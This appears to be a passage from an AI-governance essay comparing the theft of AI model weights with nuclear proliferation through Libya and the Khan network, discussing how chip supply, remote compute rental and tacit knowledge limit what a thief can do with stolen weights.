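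*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) notes that nuclear weapon designs are rarely enough without the materials and equipment to use them, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. Libya's centrifuge plant supports the point about nuclear designs, because the drawings and crates of parts never produced any enriched uranium.

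A thief needs hardware to run a stolen model. A model with one terabyte of weights would barely fit in the memory of a standard server with eight H200 chips, so two servers would be a more comfortable minimum. Training such a model takes thousands of chips, so the thief's first working copy is cheap compared with the original. The thief may also be able to rent the hardware.

Libya's 20 complete P-1 centrifuges would have needed more than a century to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, while two servers can run a stolen model on the first day.

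Chips matter much more when the thief wants to use the model on a large scale. If an H200 costs about $30,000, $160 million buys roughly 5,300 chips, enough to run about 330 copies at once at 16 chips per copy. A criminal group looking for software vulnerabilities might manage with a few copies, but a government that wanted the model to do research across its economy, or to help train a successor, would want far more than 330.

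Chips therefore resemble a plant's enrichment capacity more than its parts. They determine how much a thief can do with the weights, but have little effect on whether he can use them. Restricting chips should limit a state's ambitions more than a small group's. The reverse happened with centrifuges, since hardly any small group could have built an enrichment plant, but Pakistan built one despite years of refusals.

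Chips are harder to control than centrifuge parts because people can rent them remotely. Khan's customers could not rent time on someone else's centrifuge cascade and keep the uranium, but AI companies routinely rent computers in other countries. Mayer Brown notes that a bill before Congress would let officials regulate remote access to controlled goods, which suggests that their present authority is uncertain. A thief who uploads stolen weights to a rented server still takes a risk, because the server's owner might recognise the model or keep records that identify the customer.

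The need for tacit knowledge, which Libya lacked, is also a weaker barrier to using stolen AI weights. A team that steals weights needs skilled engineers, but they can practise legally on models with published weights. This resembles Kemp's argument that the skills needed for centrifuges became common over time, although with AI this has taken years instead of decades.

Iran began with Khan's designs and later developed its own centrifuges, but a thief cannot learn from stolen weights how to train the next model. A government that stole only weights would have a capable model that grew steadily more outdated, unless it could use the model to speed up its own research. To keep up with newer models, it would also need chips and the kind of know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to protect.

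Governments would have fewer options after a theft of weights than they had in Libya. American officials could remove the centrifuges, but nobody traced every copy of the network's electronic designs. Copies of stolen weights would be similarly hard to trace, and each would be a working model. Governments could still find, count and seize only the hardware. Even if chip controls could not stop a thief from starting to use the model, they would probably become more important after the theft.
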